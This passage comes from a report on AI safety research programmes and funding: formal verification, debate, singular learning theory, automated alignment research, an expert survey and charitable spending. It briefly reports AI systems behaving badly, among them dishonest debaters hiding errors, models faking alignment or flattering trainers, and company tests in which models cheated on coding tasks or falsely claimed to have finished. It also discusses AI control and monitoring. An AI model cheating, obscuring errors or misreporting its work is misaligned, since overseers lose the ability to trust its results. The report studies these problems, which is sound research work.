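Until recently, writing the proofs was a major obstacle. The Pentagon's DARPA showed years ago that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But verifying the software took a lot of skilled labour, which grew quickly with the size of the system. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD. AI systems have since gone further, proving results that specialists had failed to prove and writing proofs that a computer can check.

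This makes the programme much more practical, but mainly by reducing the 1 percent in the power grid example. Ammann's thesis similarly concludes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. AI can help them check by looking for hidden assumptions and for harmful plans that a specification would allow. But a misaligned AI could leave out the most important ones, and Ammann counts the reliability of these assistants among the programme's open questions.

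Making proofs easier to produce helps most with software, because engineers can describe a program exactly and don't have to estimate how it behaves. Proofs also favour defenders because they can rule out a whole class of bugs, whereas an AI system that finds bugs is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Attackers have still broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Even so, the move to cybersecurity directs ARIA's funding to an area where better theorem-proving makes the most difference.

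It also takes the programme further from the question of whether AI systems behave as intended. One participant in the discussion of Ammann's post welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that a developer's safety work could achieve little if a hostile government stole the model. Verified software is a protective technology, so it fits the idea of differential development. But a secure browser or network device is not itself an AI safety method, so a funder who wants to support research on such methods should count only part of the new spending.

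ARIA's tools may also contribute to general AI capabilities. Dalrymple wants AI companies to use them to train new models in formal reasoning, which he called a "win-win". A proof checker provides a good training signal because a model can't pass it with an answer that works only on the test cases. But models trained this way may get better at many kinds of technical work, not just verification.

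### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

While ARIA moved towards practical engineering, a group of theorists founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in 2026 to work on foundations. RESI is a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else); the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute. They want to define safety precisely, invent mechanisms that provably achieve it under stated assumptions, and find out which guarantees are impossible and whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. RESI had not yet chosen its first research topics when it set out these plans.

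RESI's founders hope to replace the cycle of testing and patching AI systems, and they take cryptography as their model. People once designed codes by trial and error, patching each one after somebody broke it. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined what it means for a code to be secure and built systems that met the definition, as long as certain mathematical problems were hard to solve. RESI points out that these systems have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power.

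The comparison with cryptography has several weaknesses. A cryptographer can define security using only messages, keys and what an attacker can compute. Much of what people mean by AI safety concerns effects on people and institutions, which again raises the problems of modelling the world and defining harm. Cryptography also relies on a secret key that the attacker lacks, and people who use a superintelligent system would have no such advantage over it. They would also want to act on the system's advice, whereas a code only has to keep the attacker out.

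The assumptions also differ. Cryptography relies on the claim that certain mathematical problems are hard, which mathematicians can spend decades attacking while the problems stay the same. A world model may become outdated as soon as people start using the AI system, partly because the system changes the world. Even in cryptography, AI systems that are good at mathematics may now test the old assumptions much more severely than human researchers did.

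The analogy works best for narrower questions like those cryptographers already study, such as how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. Goldwasser has worked on this problem for AI, and ARIA's thesis lists *Models that prove their own correctness*, a 2025 paper she co-wrote, among the work it builds on.

Cryptography took decades to mature, and RESI may not have that long. Its founders answer that a field can move quickly once the right people agree on the right questions, that AI will speed up their research, and that partial results can improve today's systems. They offer no timetable, but even an early proof that some kind of guarantee is impossible would save funders from paying to pursue it.

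## Alignment theory: the Alignment Project and Resolution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, looked for theoretical foundations for AI safety before RESI's founders did. It worked on them for most of the 2010s, then made the research a lower priority because it thought progress was too slow to matter. Since 2025, a government institute and a large charity have put much more money into alignment theory than MIRI did. They are betting that more researchers, helped by AI systems that can do mathematics, will make faster progress.

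### MIRI's early bet

MIRI's founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why MIRI put theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build this player because the tree is far too large, but the description helps programmers understand why their shortcuts work. MIRI wanted a similar theory for general intelligence.

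One of MIRI's problems concerned prediction. Ray Solomonoff had defined an ideal learner that watches the world from outside, but a real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict. Soares and Fallenstein asked what ideal prediction would mean for such a system. They also asked how a system should reason about another that is more intelligent than itself.

They chose problems whose solutions would specifically help people build aligned systems, which should limit capability spillover. They also chose work they thought people couldn't safely leave to machines. An AI system with reasons to deceive its programmers might still do good work on image recognition, but nobody should trust it to work out how to prevent deception.

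In 2017 MIRI started looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. It kept most of this research private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether this was because the researchers had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was flawed.

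In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) gave priority to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In June 2024 MIRI parted with its theory team because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such work would produce significant results in time.

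Some people disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought research was still its greatest strength and that regulators needed better technical arguments. A reader pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Progress in alignment might look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts, just as physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

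MIRI's experience is fairly weak evidence against alignment theory in general, because MIRI spent only $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and its main project tried to replace the usual way of training neural networks rather than explain it. But it does show how hard it is for outsiders to judge such research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the theory team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A funder who wanted a method that developers could use might reasonably call the same work a failure.

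### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spread its funding much more widely. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million.

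OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the new money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also argues that outside theorists would matter most if today's main methods stopped working as AI advanced. The market is likely to neglect this kind of work. OpenAI said its grant wouldn't influence which projects AISI chose.

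The Alignment Project draws on computational complexity theory, economics, game theory, cognitive science, information theory, cryptography and the theory of machine learning. Individual grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get compute. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out separate questions for each discipline so that experts can start from what they already know. Every project addresses how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, how to design systems that don't try, or both.

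AISI gives three examples of the projects it funds:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It also keeps track of where information came from and how trustworthy it is.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could influence AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget things.
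- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

The Stanford project could have considerable capability spillover. The researchers will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, gains any AI company would want. The work may still be worth funding, but AISI should judge it partly by whether the method makes training easier to predict or steer.

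Funding 60 projects protects AISI if one theory turns out to be wrong, as MIRI's may have been. But small teams at different universities may take years to notice that one has solved part of another's problem, and few of them can build the software needed to try their ideas on large models. Members of AISI's alignment team thought a single large organisation could do this better.

### Resolution

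Resolution is a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its seven founders came from AISI and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist and had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI. The founders from Timaeus were Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics. The founders want to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, in divisions whose directors choose their own research.

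In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for compute. The $108 million alone would have covered MIRI's annual spending for at least 14 years. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

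Resolution's founders want principled reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. They think AI companies mostly react to problems they find in existing models, using methods that work, though no one knows when they will fail. Resolution plans to pursue several theories at once. The founders don't consider any single theory highly likely to succeed, and they admit that all of the theories could fail.

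They give two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. If they find only evidence that alignment is hard, they can say so more loudly as an independent group. They also think that safety teams inside companies get drawn towards urgent problems with current models and end up pursuing too few ideas. However, companies may not share their best models with outsiders, or may require expensive security first.

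At first, much of the grant will pay people who were already working on alignment theory. Its benefits therefore depend on new recruits, closer collaboration and access to AI. The founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may make it harder for other groups to recruit. They also don't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring, so the grant does less to train new researchers than one might expect from its size.

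### Debate as a way to judge difficult work

Irving's best-known idea is debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic rules:

1. Both systems see a question and give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to what the other has said.
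3. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system has a reason to look for a better suggestion or expose a flaw in the other's, so the judge doesn't have to compare every place in the world. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it.

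Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives some reason to think a limited judge could settle very hard questions. Suppose the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the problems in the class P, and it can handle the class NP if it is given an answer and supporting evidence to check. Irving and colleagues showed that if two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

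Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks her for separate counts for the numbers below 500,000 and the rest. If her two counts add up to her total, at least one must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds, she has made a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether one number is prime.

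Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one version, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. With about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify the step. The judge then reads 3 more, which are the step's two inputs and its result. A calculation a thousand times longer adds only about 10 bits.

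These results don't prove that debate will work with people. Human judges have biases, and many questions don't break down into steps that are clearly right or wrong. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". In their one experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Later experiments with language models as debaters and judges have also had some encouraging results.

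A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In earlier experiments, a dishonest debater could split a false claim into many difficult pieces, so that the honest debater knew there was an error but couldn't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) described debates in which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, so they lose much of the benefit of going straight to the disputed point.

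*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it's too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show which estimates are wrong.

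However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only with an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities, a condition called stability. This restriction is sensible when people can make only rough judgements, but nobody knows how many important arguments meet it. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem in practice.

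Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the theory predicts. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that systems trained on this kind of debate often learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped exchanging useful information. Resolution's founders write that debate would be useless if ordinary training couldn't reach the safe strategies, which is one reason they want to combine debate with research on how neural networks learn.

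### Asymptotic guarantees and singular learning theory

Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees for training methods such as debate. A guarantee of this kind promises that the chance of unsafe behaviour will fall to a tolerably low level if developers use enough data, training time or other resources. It doesn't necessarily tell them how much is enough. For example, suppose a theorem shows that

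P(unsafe) ≤ C / √n

where n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. If C is 10, a million examples bring the limit down to 1 percent. If C is 10,000, developers need a trillion examples for the same result. A theorem that doesn't give the value of C is true in both cases, but it can't tell a company whether the model it has just trained is safe.

Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simple learning methods, but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to do so. It plans to prove what would follow if training met certain assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Developers could use such a proof to learn which conditions matter and to notice when they are relying on one that doesn't hold. The proof would still fall well short of showing that a particular model is safe.

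Singular learning theory could help researchers find out which assumptions are realistic. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to study models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Two solutions may fit the training data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The theory predicts which one learning will favour, using a quantity called the free energy:

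F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error per example, and λ is small when many nearby settings work almost equally well. Learning favours the solution with the lower F.

Suppose solution A has an error of 0.101 and a λ of 10, while solution B has an error of 0.100 and a λ of 100. With a million examples, F is about 101,140 for A and 101,380 for B, so learning favours A. With two million, F is about 202,150 for A and 201,450 for B, so learning favours B. If A meant answering honestly and B meant saying what the trainers liked to hear, a safety test halfway through training could give the wrong impression of the finished model.

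The theory can't identify which solution is honest, and it describes an ideal learner that considers all possible parameter settings at once, whereas developers use gradient descent, which changes one set step by step. Timaeus has applied the theory to models with billions of parameters, but nobody can yet use it to rule out dangerous behaviour. Resolution's founders think the theory may show when and where to intervene in training, while debate could help people decide what behaviour to reward. As with interpretability, the research could also make AI more capable. Resolution says it will publish openly by default, after checking whether its results could be misused.

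### Proofs as a filter on automated research

Resolution is relying on AI to do much of this research. When it launched, its founders pointed out that AI had recently settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. AI systems have since proved much harder results. Someone who agreed with MIRI in 2024 that theory was too slow now has a good reason to reconsider.

Faster research is useful only if people can tell which results are right. Resolution's founders argue that theory makes this easier, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Researchers can check a theory's proofs and also test its predictions, which gives them two ways to catch a false idea.

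Proofs are much better at filtering out AI agents' wrong results when they don't share assumptions with the experiments. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are right, and experiments let through 9 of the right results and 45 of the 90 wrong ones. Only one in six of the surviving results is right. If proofs then let through nine-tenths of the remaining right results and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 64 percent of the final results are right. But if the experiments and proofs share a mistaken assumption, the proofs may let through half of the remaining wrong results, and only about 26 percent of the final results would be right.

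An earlier version of the prover-estimator debate paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. Experiments might never have revealed such a precise mistake, so this supports Resolution's case. But it also shows that a proof can mislead, since the original authors, including Irving, had published one that was wrong. Even when a proof is correct, people have to judge whether definitions such as stability describe real debates well enough, just as they have to judge the specifications in ARIA's programme. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

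*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this remaining judgement is dangerous to automate. All four authors were at AISI, and two of them, Irving and Pfau, later helped found Resolution. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next one is safe. It argues that people could end up with a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the research.

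The problem comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system will cause a disaster by giving it the chance to cause one, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss more of the mistakes in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may also have far more work to check, and may eventually face arguments they can't follow.

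Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if they all share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence when it is wrong, the chance is about 5 percent, or roughly 50 times as high. Existing forms of debate don't solve this problem, because they have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

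Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests that show why people can't rely on an agent's own report of its results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People can catch many such failures today, but they will have more trouble with research that takes an expert months to check.

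The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Problems with checking AI work will also slow automated capability research, so companies have strong reasons to solve them. But he worries that they may solve them too late, and that some alignment research will remain unusually hard to evaluate. Resolution's approach makes sense if it can turn part of that research into mathematics, but it shouldn't lead anyone to trust AI with the final decision about whether a system is safe.

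### Whether automation favours safety or capability

AI already does a substantial share of research at the leading companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's estimate is based on ratings by its own models, so it may be less reliable than a count of finished tasks.

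A funder can't learn from these totals how much automation helps safety research in particular. There are good reasons to expect it to help capability research more. Developers can quickly measure whether a model has become faster or more accurate, whereas alignment researchers often have only indirect evidence. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that companies can judge capability by their revenue and try again after a failure, while a serious failure of alignment may be permanent. He thought capability research might be easier to automate however hard people worked on automating alignment research.

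OpenAI's results suggest, though, that easy measurement doesn't ensure that agents will succeed at a task. Its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to serve models to users, even though engineers can test such code. AI's recent success in mathematics also gives alignment theorists an advantage over researchers in less formal areas of safety.

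The relative speed of capability and safety research may depend heavily on how much of each AI can automate. Suppose AI takes over 60 percent of capability work and 30 percent of safety work, completes its share almost instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. Capability research would become 2.5 times as fast and safety research only 1.4 times as fast, so safety would fall further behind.

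Money will also limit what independent researchers can do. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If 60 people at Resolution used as much for 250 days a year, it would cost $36 million a year, and the firm part of the grant would run out in three years even if it paid no salaries. Resolution's founders expect to need at least ten times their original target of $100 million to $150 million if automation works. At that rate of use, OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would pay for about a year of AI use by 12 or 13 of its own researchers.

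Before paying for automation on that scale, funders could support tests of whether people can catch its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking one team to use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another uses AI to find them. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so researchers can compare the agents' conclusions with known answers.

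## How experts rank research directions and what funders pay for

A funder can't master interpretability, debate, formal proofs and dozens of other methods, but it can consult experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The largest grants of 2026 only partly match the specialists' ranking.

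### How the survey produced a ranking

Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them. For each area, they gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
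- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues then averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. These are some of the results:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
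|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
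| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
| Analysing how training finds its solutions | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Six of the top ten areas concern evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the bottom three all concern the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Experts ranked interpretability research high when it tested whether the methods work in practice, but low when it aimed to find features and circuits. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view later that year.

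A high promise score doesn't measure how much good the next $10 million would do. Respondents rate importance on the assumption that researchers solve the whole problem, but they rate tractability only on measurable progress. Suppose $10 million would solve 2 percent of one problem and 30 percent of another, and respondents consider both significant progress. The two areas could get the same score, even though the money would solve 15 times as much of the second problem.

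The chosen budget of $10 million over two years also affected the results. Controlling who can access a model and through which interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues think this kind of security work needs larger and longer programmes. A funder with $200 million might reasonably start with the areas that rank low because they are expensive.

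### Who answered, and how few

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers illustrate the 105 areas, and about one in ten took part. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics, and 84 percent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science. Only one worked for a government. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check whether people favoured their own research. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because they were rating fields they had chosen to work in.

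On average, about five people rated each area. The top area ranked first because of three importance ratings, all of them 5. If a fourth person had answered "neutral", its promise score would have dropped to 19.1, tying it for fourth. The last-placed area also had only three raters. Different people rated different areas, so a field could rank near the bottom because its specialists are strict raters.

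Respondents disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, the area that includes the design behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Its average tractability score of 3.33 suggests mild optimism, but the standard deviation was about 1.7 on a scale only four points wide. Some specialists evidently thought $10 million would do a lot and others thought it would do almost nothing, so a funder would learn more from their reasons than from the average.

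Twenty-nine areas, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, had too few ratings to rank, so the survey does not show how valuable they are. It also did not rank tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a topic that has become much more pressing since the survey closed in March 2025.

Even with a perfect ranking of areas, a funder would still have to know whether a good team has a good proposal and whether someone else would pay for it. Frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, though O'Brien and colleagues think the work still gets too little money. Their case for outside funding is stronger for the sixth-ranked area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that testers haven't measured, because a developer may prefer to satisfy regulators by understating what its model can do. A funder also has to consider whether safety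 research could help people build more capable models. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would do this and so cancel out its benefits.

### What AI researchers say and what they publish

A much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about safety research as a whole. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 70 percent said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues put the response rate at 15 percent.

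This is good evidence that support for safety research extends well beyond the people who do it. But respondents didn't have to say what society should give up for it. Someone could answer "much more" and still want most of the money to go to capability research. Respondents were also judging the level of effort in 2023, which has since risen.

Publications give a rough idea of how much AI safety research has grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Their most common subject was interpretability.

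Other counts give different shares because they define safety and AI research differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12 percent. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a much wider collection of AI research up to the end of 2023 and found that safety research was growing fast but remained a tiny part of the total.

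These percentages can't be used to estimate shares of spending, because a theoretical paper may cost one salary, while a training experiment may also need a lot of compute. If companies publish their safety results but keep their best capability research secret, safety's share of papers will be higher than its share of the work. A classifier based only on titles and abstracts also relies on researchers' own descriptions of their work, so it can't detect safetywashing.

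### Where charitable money goes

The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It planned to spend $40 million on technical proposals over about five months, typically through grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. The call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, tests of whether monitoring can contain a misaligned AI, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high bar for three others, including entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence.

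Open Philanthropy's favourites overlap with the areas the experts ranked highly in deception, oversight and control. But it acknowledged that its list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew. A funder can hardly avoid this bias, since it has to judge the applications. As a result, hiring one new evaluator may change which research gets money.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, 35 times the sum that the survey's respondents had in mind when they judged tractability.

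Some of the new grants match the survey's rankings well. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which works in the top-ranked area, measuring and forecasting AI progress. They also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Monitoring agents ranked fourth in the survey, and control of untrusted models ranked 15th. The $160 million grant to Resolution matches the rankings less well, because its founders are best known for debate, which ranked 32nd.

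The grant isn't necessarily a mistake. Debate scored above 4 for importance but was marked down on tractability, which respondents judged assuming a much smaller sum and before AI systems became so good at mathematics. Still, it would be wrong to cite expert opinion in 2025 as support for the grant. It has to be justified by the quality of the team and the possibility that theory will now progress faster.

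Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes the funder's 2026 attempt to create new organisations. Tailwind looks for founders rather than choosing among research proposals, and it uses talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Founders can propose ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list, so the programme depends less on a ranking of research areas than the 2025 call did.

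### Estimating the total

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, gives the most complete estimate of charitable spending:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
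| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | at least $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

These figures are rough. The estimate for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is twice the rise in the total on its website between January and June 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on the $130 million it had already granted and its plans for all causes. Some money may also be counted twice when one funder gives to another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient comes from the public grants in two of Coefficient's funds. It is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the funds also cover subjects such as policy. Even so, a threefold increase in one year is too large to be an artefact of the method.

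*A Genealogy of AI Safety* collected individual government grants and programmes by hand up to June 2026. It attributes $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million to ARIA, $36.5 million to Canada, $20 million to the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million to Australia. These totals cover several years and include institutions and programmes that do more than research on safety methods. ARIA, for instance, has since moved much of its money into cybersecurity.

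The same work's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. The five sums add up to about $309 million, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. Hand-collected records probably miss more charitable grants than government programmes, because governments announce large budgets while charities make many small grants, some of them private.

Companies also give grants, often as free use of their products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One suggested project would train a model in defensive computer security and then measure how much the training also helped attackers. Such a grant costs the company less than cash and brings it users, but it can be valuable to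 a researcher who lacks compute.

The biggest gap in the estimates is what companies spend on their own safety research. Headcounts offer a clue. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, but she says the estimate is rough, and it depends on whether one counts engineers who do safety work as part of another job.

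Total AI investment is far larger than any of these sums. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which its organisers intended partly to encourage investment in safety, says AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. That means hundreds of billions of dollars, so $1.8 billion would be well under 1 percent of the total. But much of this investment buys data centres that also serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of research.

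### Are there enough people to fund?

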